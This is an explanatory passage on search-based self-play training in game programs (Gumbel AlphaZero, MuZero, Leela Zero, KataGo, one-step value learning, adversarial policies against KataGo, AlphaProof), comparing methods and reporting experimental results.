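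### What goes wrong with few simulations

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample with the same three moves and only two simulations. A player who tries the two most probable moves and picks the better one always gets 0, while a player who draws a move from the network's policy without searching gets 0.2 on average, because one draw in five is C.

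Their paper does not apply PUCT to these numbers. Under PUCT, the first two simulations go to A and B, so the visit counts are 1, 1 and 0, and a policy trained to match them also earns 0. The network would learn to stop playing C, the only good move. The visit distribution stays worse than the prior until the fourth simulation, which tries C.

The exact solution $\bar\pi$ avoids this loss. After two simulations all three search values are zero, counting C's as zero because the search has not tried it, so $\bar\pi$ stays equal to the prior. After four simulations C has a quarter of the visits, but $\bar\pi$ already gives it 0.79. Grill and colleagues list this delay as one weakness of visit counts, since a newly discovered good move needs many more simulations before the target reflects it. The quick response also has a drawback, because if C's single value of 1 were a mistake by the network,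 $\bar\pi$ would put 0.79 on a bad move.

Grill and colleagues tested whether the faster target helps in practice, using a scaled-down version of MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, which searches with a learned model of the game. On the Atari game Ms. Pacman, which has at most 18 actions, they compared visit counts with $\bar\pi$ as the training target, as the rule for acting and as the rule for choosing moves inside the search. With five simulations, most of the gain came from training on $\bar\pi$. With 50, changing the training target made no noticeable difference, and the remaining gain came from using $\bar\pi$ inside the search, where positions deep in the tree still get few visits. With about 24 or more simulations, the version using $\bar\pi$ for all three scored about the same as the original.

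Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, go further and compute $\bar\pi$ at every position in the tree. Their search divides its simulations in advance according to the priors, then works back from the leaves, computing each position's policy from the values below it. Because these values do not affect which positions the search visits, the network can evaluate all positions at one depth together. In Othello, a search of 1,024 simulations from a single position took 8.9 milliseconds instead of 390. With 64 positions searched at once, as a program might do in training, the new method was three to seven times faster. Frankston and Howard report that networks trained this way reach the same quality in about a third of the time, so a useful training target doesn't have to come from PUCT's visit counts. However, the method gives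 no probability to a move that receives no simulations, so it can still drop a good move with a low prior.

### The Gumbel remedy

Danihelka and colleagues designed Gumbel AlphaZero, whose search improves on the network even when it can try only a few moves. At the root, the search works as follows.

1. **Draw candidates.** For each move, the program draws a random number $g(a)$ from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to $\log p_a$. The move with the highest total is an ordinary random draw from the network's policy. The top $m$ moves are $m$ different draws, as if the program drew moves one by one without putting them back.
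2. **Eliminate the weaker half, repeatedly.** Sequential halving divides the simulations equally among several rounds. Every remaining candidate gets the same number of visits in a round, and then the lower-scoring half drops out. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates there are four rounds of 50, so each candidate gets about 3 visits in the opening round and the last two get 25 each in the final.
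3. **Play the survivor.** The score in each round is $g(a)+\log p_a+\sigma(q_a)$, where $\sigma$ is an increasing function that sets how much the values count. The program plays the move that is left.
4. **Complete the values for training.** A move that the search visited keeps its search value. An unvisited move gets an estimate of the network's average value in the position. The training target is then proportional to $p_a e^{\sigma(q_a)}$, with these completed values in place of $q_a$.

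The guarantee holds because steps 1 and 3 use the same random numbers. Without the value term, the highest-scoring candidate would be a draw from the network's policy, and this draw is always among the candidates. Adding the value term can replace it only with a move of higher value, because the replacement had a lower score without that term. So the chosen move is at least as good as the network's draw every time, and so also on average.

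In the example, two draws without replacement include C about 49% of the time. When C is drawn, the program almost always plays it under the paper's usual setting for $\sigma$, so the expected value is about 0.49 instead of 0.2. Completing the values helps even when the draws are A and B. If the network correctly estimates the position's average value at 0.2 and the search values both moves at 0, the target raises C's probability even though no simulation tried it.

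The proofs assume correct values and compare the policies over a single move. Extending the result to a whole game requires the policy iteration argument, which covers one player against a fixed opponent. AlphaGo Zero's root noise has no comparable guarantee because it can make an already optimal policy worse.

Danihelka and colleagues tested the idea on 9×9 Go by using 2, 4, 16, 32 or 200 simulations per move during training. All the programs used 800 simulations in the rating games, so differences in rating reflect what the networks had learned. Ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. Each setting had only two training runs, but the difference between learning and not learning is large.

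Much of the benefit seems to come from how the search samples and compares candidate moves. Danihelka and colleagues also trained the network to predict only the chosen move, without completed values, and judged that this simpler target would be enough for many applications. With 400 simulations per move, the Gumbel versions were still at least as good as MuZero on full-sized Go and AlphaZero on chess, but no longer decisively better. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used even more simulations per move in training, well above the range where visit counts failed on the small board.

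### Search for targets, for data and for play

Search can help by giving the network a better target, by choosing the moves in the training games, which determine the positions the network sees, and by choosing the moves in final play. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2021) separated these uses in MuZero. MuZero was trained ten times on each of eight tasks: three simulated robot control tasks (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid), two Atari games (Hero and Ms. Pacman), a small maze game, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and 9×9 Go.

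In the table, an untrained network scores 0 and full MuZero, which uses deep search for everything, scores 100. In all three columns, the final network plays without search. A search one move deep produced the training targets wherever deep search did not.

| Task | Deep search for targets only | Deep search for data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman (maze game) | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
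| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

With deep search used for neither the training targets nor data collection, the median was 46.7. Using it for either one adds about 20 points, and using it for both adds about 44. Results varied widely between tasks. Sokoban, where one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, needs deep search in its targets. Hero and Minipacman did best with one-step targets and data collected with deep search.

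The right-hand column also shows how much of the search a network can learn to reproduce. In most tasks the network alone keeps around 90% of the full program's score. In Go, full MuZero won 72% of games against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, while the same trained network playing without search won 40%. This is a drop of about 235 Elo, much less than AlphaGo Zero's, though the board was smaller and the searches shorter. Go seems to be one of the games where a search is hard to compress into a single pass of the network.

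The search did not have to be very deep to produce good targets. When Hamrick and colleagues limited it to two moves ahead during training, they still got reasonable results in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees helped in both.

### Where the values are unreliable

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the trained program's search with a breadth-first one, which ignores the prior, tries every move and chooses the one with the highest value. Sokoban has five moves, so five simulations are enough to evaluate each once. The program played much worse with this search than the network did alone, even when an exact simulator of the game replaced the learned model. If the values had been accurate everywhere, the search should have easily improved play.

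Their explanation is that the values are least accurate after moves that the policy rarely makes, because few such positions appear in training. A search that picks the highest of several noisy values will often pick the most overestimated one. Besides making a short search cautious, the penalty for leaving the prior also helps by keeping the search mostly in positions where its values have been trained. Danihelka and colleagues saw a related effect in the Atari game Beam Rider, where giving the values too much weight relative to the prior lowered the score.

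A similar problem arises when a whole game is unfamiliar. Hamrick and colleagues trained programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they fell sharply. Searching with the exact simulator worked better, especially for programs trained on few mazes, but scores leveled off far below those of programs trained on the test mazes. More search could not make up for a policy and value function that had not generalized.

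Networks generalize more easily in self-play on a fixed board, because the new positions resemble those in training. The Hex apprentices that outplayed earlier experts, and AlphaGo Zero's rating without search, show that much of what a network learns carries over to these positions. However, both results are averages over normal games, and attackers of Go programs deliberately look for positions unlike those in normal games.

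### Learning values without a tree search

If the values were accurate after every move, looking one move ahead might be enough. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained a program that works this way. It has a value network, no policy network and no tree search. In each position $s$ it evaluates every legal move and sets the training target for the value to

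$$y(s)=\max_a\left[R(s,a)-\gamma V(s_a)\right]$$

Here $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, and $R(s,a)$ is the result if the move ends the game and zero otherwise. $V(s_a)$ has a minus sign because it is the value for the opponent, and $\gamma$, at most 1, can reduce the weight of distant results. During training on the smaller games, the program plays the best move 70% of the time and a random one otherwise, which adds unusual positions that a confident policy would leave out.

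Researchers have long considered this kind of training risky because the network learns from its own estimates on games that include random moves, so errors can compound. None of the 20 runs on either main test game diverged. Boige and colleagues suggest that errors may partly cancel in two-player games, since an overestimate for one side is an underestimate for the other one move earlier, but they have not tested this.

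Connect Four and 7×7 Hex were chosen because exact solvers exist for both, so values and moves could be compared with perfect play. The AlphaZero baseline used 32 to 512 simulations and learned from the same number of positions and updates. The one-step program had more accurate values than AlphaZero at every search length in both games. It also made fewer mistakes than any AlphaZero version in Hex, and was close to the best of them in Connect Four.

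In direct matches against AlphaZero with 512 simulations, it scored −0.09 in Connect Four and 0.38 in Hex (69% of games won), on a scale from −1 for losing every game to 1 for winning every game. It needed at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, compared with 512 for AlphaZero. Training on Connect Four took about two hours, compared with two days for the 512-simulation AlphaZero, though not always on the same hardware.

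These results show that strong play in small games doesn't require policy targets made by search. They don't isolate what such targets contribute, because the two programs also learn values differently. AlphaZero learns them from the noisy final results of its games, while the one-step program learns them from the best next position. When Boige and colleagues put the one-step program's values into AlphaZero's search and kept AlphaZero's policy, the search made fewer mistakes, so AlphaZero's weakness in these games comes at least partly from its value targets.

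The advantage did not last on larger boards. In Othello and 9×9 Go, the one-step program kept improving but remained weaker than MiniZero, an independent AlphaZero implementation searching with 200 simulations. Replacing MiniZero's values with the one-step program's did make MiniZero stronger. But the combination still used a policy that MiniZero had trained on search results, so it is not evidence that a Go program can do without such a policy. Boige and colleagues did not test chess or full-sized Go. They suggest that search may matter more for choosing moves during play than for learning values. Testing the policy targets themselves would require holding the value targets fixed and comparing policies trained with and without search, on a game large enough that looking one move ahead is insufficient.

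## What MuZero, Leela Zero and KataGo kept and changed

MuZero, Leela Zero and KataGo all train a network to predict the results of its own search, as AlphaZero does. MuZero learns a model of the game instead of using the rules, Leela Zero ran on volunteers' computers instead of DeepMind's, and KataGo learns more from each simulation.

### MuZero searches without the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves there, and to recognize the end of a game. In Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, three learned functions take over these jobs:

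- The representation function, $s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t)$, turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a grid of numbers called the hidden state.
- The dynamics function, $r^k,s^k=g(s^{k-1},a^k)$, takes a hidden state and a move, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function, $\mathbf{p}^k,v^k=f(s^k)$, gives move probabilities and a value, like AlphaZero's network.

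The search tree consists of hidden states. Each simulation descends the tree using a version of PUCT, then calls the dynamics and prediction functions once each to add a new state. MuZero uses the real rules only at the root, to exclude illegal moves. Further down, the search could try an illegal move or continue past the end of the game. In practice, the network soon learns to give illegal moves almost no probability, and it is trained to keep predicting the same result once a game is over.

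For training, the program picks a position from a stored game, computes its hidden state and feeds in the next five moves of that game. The loss adds up the errors at the starting state and after each move:

$$\text{loss}=c\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[L_{\text{policy}}(\mathbf{p}^k,\boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k})+L_{\text{value}}(v^k,z_{t+k})+L_{\text{reward}}(r^k,u_{t+k})\right]$$

Here $u$ is the observed reward, $z$ the value target and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ the visit distribution. At $k=3$, for example, the network must predict the visit distribution of a search run three moves later, without seeing that board. The loss never compares the hidden state with the real position, so the hidden state can omit any detail that doesn't help these predictions.

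In board games, $z$ is the final result and there is no reward term. An Atari video game can last 30 minutes and award points throughout, so there MuZero adds up ten steps of rewards and uses the search's own value estimate $\nu$ for the rest:

$$z_t=u_{t+1}+\gamma u_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{9}u_{t+10}+\gamma^{10}\nu_{t+10}$$

With $\gamma=0.997$, the search's estimate has a weight of 0.97. Using an estimate inside a target is called bootstrapping. With bootstrapping, MuZero doesn't have to wait for the end of a long game, but errors in the search's values can enter the training data.

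In Go, MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero when both used 800 simulations per move, although its network had 16 residual blocks instead of 20. It trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds but still matched AlphaZero when both searched for 10 seconds, so errors in its learned model did not build up enough to spoil much longer searches.

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested MuZero on 57 Atari games, scoring random play as 0% and a human tester as 100%. MuZero's median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best method, which uses no search. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the games. It scored zero points in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare and human testers averaged 4,753 points. A program that has never found a reward has no basis for ranking moves in its search.

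Searching during play helped much less in Atari than in Go. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then leveled off, and the policy network did well without any search. Search seems to have mattered more during training. On Ms. Pacman, the MuZero team replaced MuZero's training with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action without search. With the same network size and amount of training, the Q-learning version learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. It also played without search, so the difference in training targets may not explain the whole gap.

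In online expert iteration, old training labels come from weaker experts. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze addresses this by searching stored positions again with the latest network and training on the new visit distributions in 80% of updates. A recent copy of the network also refreshes the value targets. Fresh labels make old games worth reusing, so Reanalyze draws two training samples per stored position instead of 0.1. With 200 million frames of play per game, 1% of what the standard version used, it reached a median of 731%, compared with 431% for the best earlier method at that amount of play. Reanalyze needs less play, but searching old positions again uses computation that could have produced new games.

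### Leela Zero moves self-play to volunteers' computers

DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero's method but not its code or trained networks. In 2017 the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero, an open-source version. Volunteers generated its self-play games on their own computers. Training took years, starting with small networks and moving up to 40 residual blocks, the size of AlphaGo Zero's larger network. Leela Chess Zero, a sister project, applied the AlphaZero method to chess.

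Facebook's replication, ELF OpenGo, used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) gives the total as 74 GPU-years. Leela Zero at various points trained on games from ELF's networks, which were stronger than its own at the time. It was then partly imitating ELF's tree search, which probably sped up its learning. Leela Zero's progress therefore doesn't show how fast a program learns from its own search alone, though its last networks were much stronger than ELF's.

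### KataGo gets more training from less search

Wu's program, KataGo, overtook ELF after 19 days of training on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years. With 1,600 simulations per move on each side, KataGo won 239 of 400 games. It still started from random play and used no human games, but it reached this level with about one-fiftieth of ELF's computation.

Part of the saving comes from playout cap randomization, which KataGo uses to resolve a conflict between the policy and value targets. A whole game gives only one noisy result for training the value output, so that output benefits from many games with quick searches. The policy output needs longer searches, because a short search barely departs from the prior and the network learns little from it. At first, KataGo gave a random quarter of moves a full search of 600 simulations and the rest 100, and trained only on the fully searched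 positions.

KataGo averages 225 simulations per move. With the same computation, it therefore plays about 2.7 times as many games as it would if it searched every move fully, and still produces two-thirds as many policy targets. It also turns off root noise in the quick searches to make their moves as strong as possible.

Root noise can fail to reveal a good move if the move's initial evaluation is poor, since the search then abandons it. KataGo therefore guarantees every root move that the search has tried a minimum number of simulations:

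$$n_{\text{forced}}(a)=\sqrt{2\,P(s,a)\sum_b n(s,b)}$$

In a KataGo search of 600 simulations, a move with a prior of 0.10 after noise gets at least 11. Most such moves are bad, and training on the raw visit distribution would teach the network to play them. Before recording the target, KataGo removes forced simulations that PUCT would not have chosen, then drops any move left with only one simulation. This separates exploration from the policy target, whereas AlphaZero uses the same counts for both.

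KataGo's network also predicts the final score and which player will own each point on the board. If a player loses because one corner group dies, the ownership target shows which part of the board the network predicted wrongly, which the result alone can't show. The network also predicts the opponent's next move, and it has extra layers that combine information from the whole board.

To measure each change, Wu removed one at a time in training runs of about two days.

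| Removed from KataGo | Elo lost | Increase in training time for the same strength |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Whole-board layers | 176 | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and minor optimizations | 161 | 1.55 times |
| Playout cap randomization | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Prediction of the opponent's move | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Forced playouts and target pruning | 53 | 1.25 times |

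If the effects multiply, together they give a speedup of about nine times, well short of fifty. Wu suspects that several techniques would have helped more in longer runs and that differences in implementation account for some of the rest. The four changes that don't depend on Go contribute a factor of about 3.6. Knowledge of Go, in the inputs and the ownership and score targets, contributes a further factor of 2.6, so it was still useful even though AlphaZero had shown that it wasn't necessary.

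A later training run, which ended in June 2020, made KataGo significantly stronger than Leela Zero's best official networks, according to KataGo's project page. The project then followed Leela Zero in having volunteers generate its training games. They have produced 106 million games since November 2020, according to KataGo's training site, including about 408,000 from 62 contributors in the latest week counted. In late summer 2026 the project began moving its self-play to transformers, the type of network used in large language models, after finding them stronger and more efficient than its earlier networks.

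### Starting positions and small budgets

AlphaZero starts every game from the opening position, even when it already plays the opening well. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, instead start half the games from positions that the program has recently misjudged. They measure the misjudgment, or regret, of position $s_t$ by comparing the search's values for the moves played from there on with the final result:

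$$\mathcal{R}(s_t)=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\left(V(s_i)-z\right)^2$$

A program that keeps estimating 0.8 and then loses gets a regret of about 3.2, while accurate estimates give a regret near zero. An extra network output picks out promising positions that the search examined but the game never reached.

This method beat standard AlphaZero training by 76 Elo on 9×9 Go, 70 on 10×10 Othello and 84 on 11×11 Hex. All methods trained on the same number of positions, but its iterations took about 25% longer with the small networks in these tests. With a larger, well-trained 9×9 Go network, the overhead was only about 3%. Further training with regret-based starts raised that network's win rate against KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%, while further standard training raised it only to 70.2%.

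KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a similar approach. One of its strongest 9×9 networks trained for several months on varied positions, including many that the main networks had misjudged.

Simulations can also be more useful late in training than early on. *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) gradually increased the number of simulations per move, for example from 2 to 200 with an average of 16. In 9×9 Go and Othello, this produced significantly stronger programs than spreading the same total evenly across training.

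*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a chess program trained from random weights in 2.5 days on eight consumer GPUs. Renting the machine for the final run cost $43.20, not counting earlier experiments. With 100,000 simulations per move, the program scored 53% against Stockfish 13 limited to 200,000 positions per move, for an estimated rating of 3,251. Without search, its rating was about 1,660.

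KataGo's mix of full and quick searches did not carry over to chess. Chess games are shorter than Go games and their results are often clearer, so the extra finished games seemed to be worth less than the lost policy targets. Braun also trained a network to decide which positions needed more search. With about the same average compute, this produced targets closer to those of a much deeper search, but the resulting players were 60–100 Elo weaker, so agreement with a deep search is not enough to make a good training target. One possible explanation is that the targets from positions with little search were accurate but close to what the network already predicted, so the network learned nothing new from them.

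### Programs trained to beat KataGo

Self-play programs had known weaknesses before anyone attacked them systematically. *Updates and a New Run*, a post from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, mentions weaknesses in large-scale fights and with particular unusual shapes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such weaknesses by training an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo.

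The adversary learned by an AlphaZero-style method, but it played against KataGo instead of itself and trained only on its own moves. Its search predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, without access to the network's weights. The adversary started from random weights and played early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones with more search.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under computer scoring rules. A rule against early passes stopped this trick completely. The group then trained another adversary against KataGo with the new rule in place, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. These are its results against the original KataGo, using 600 simulations per move itself:

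| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, and running 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Averaging evaluations across the search tree usually cancels a network's errors, but it presumably helps much less here because the network misjudges the ring throughout the tree.

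The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they place all players on a single scale. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from its game records, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot and also beat Leela Zero. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF without training on either. These rates are low, but ELF had won all 20 of its games against leading professionals.

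KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, even when KataGo used only a small search. After the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 simulations and 17.5% at 100,000.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three stronger defenses:

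- KataGo continued training on ring positions and added positions from newer attacks. Another adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 simulations.
- KataGo and an adversary trained against each other in turn for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat the earlier adversaries, but the last one won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. A separately trained adversary won 81% at 512 simulations, using less than 5% as much computation as the defended program.
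- A transformer replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods. Ring attacks beat this version too.

The transformer result makes convolutional networks an unlikely cause and suggests that KataGo's 2026 change of network will not remove the weakness by itself. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only itself rarely meets a strategy it would not choose, so it may never learn that it misjudges these rings. But missing examples cannot fully explain the weakness, because the defended networks had trained on many rings and still misjudged new variations that people handle easily. A program that learns only from its own games can therefore be superhuman against ordinary opponents and still make errors that another program can find with a fraction of the original training compute.

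### AlphaProof applies the loop to mathematics

AlphaProof, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, searches for mathematical proofs instead of winning moves. A network suggests the next step of a proof and estimates how promising the current state is. A tree search guided by this network is the expert, and the network trains on the proofs that the search finds. The proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. To create practice problems, DeepMind used a language model to translate millions of statements into Lean.

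In Go, the training result records only how a position turned out when the program played itself. AlphaProof's proofs are checked by Lean, which doesn't depend on an opponent, so AlphaProof may fail to find a proof, but an invalid one cannot count as a success. Even a mistranslated problem can be useful practice if AlphaProof proves or disproves the statement as written.

When a problem is especially hard, AlphaProof generates many variations of it and trains on them before solving the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the contest. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the computation took days, while contestants had nine hours. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two programs scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal result.
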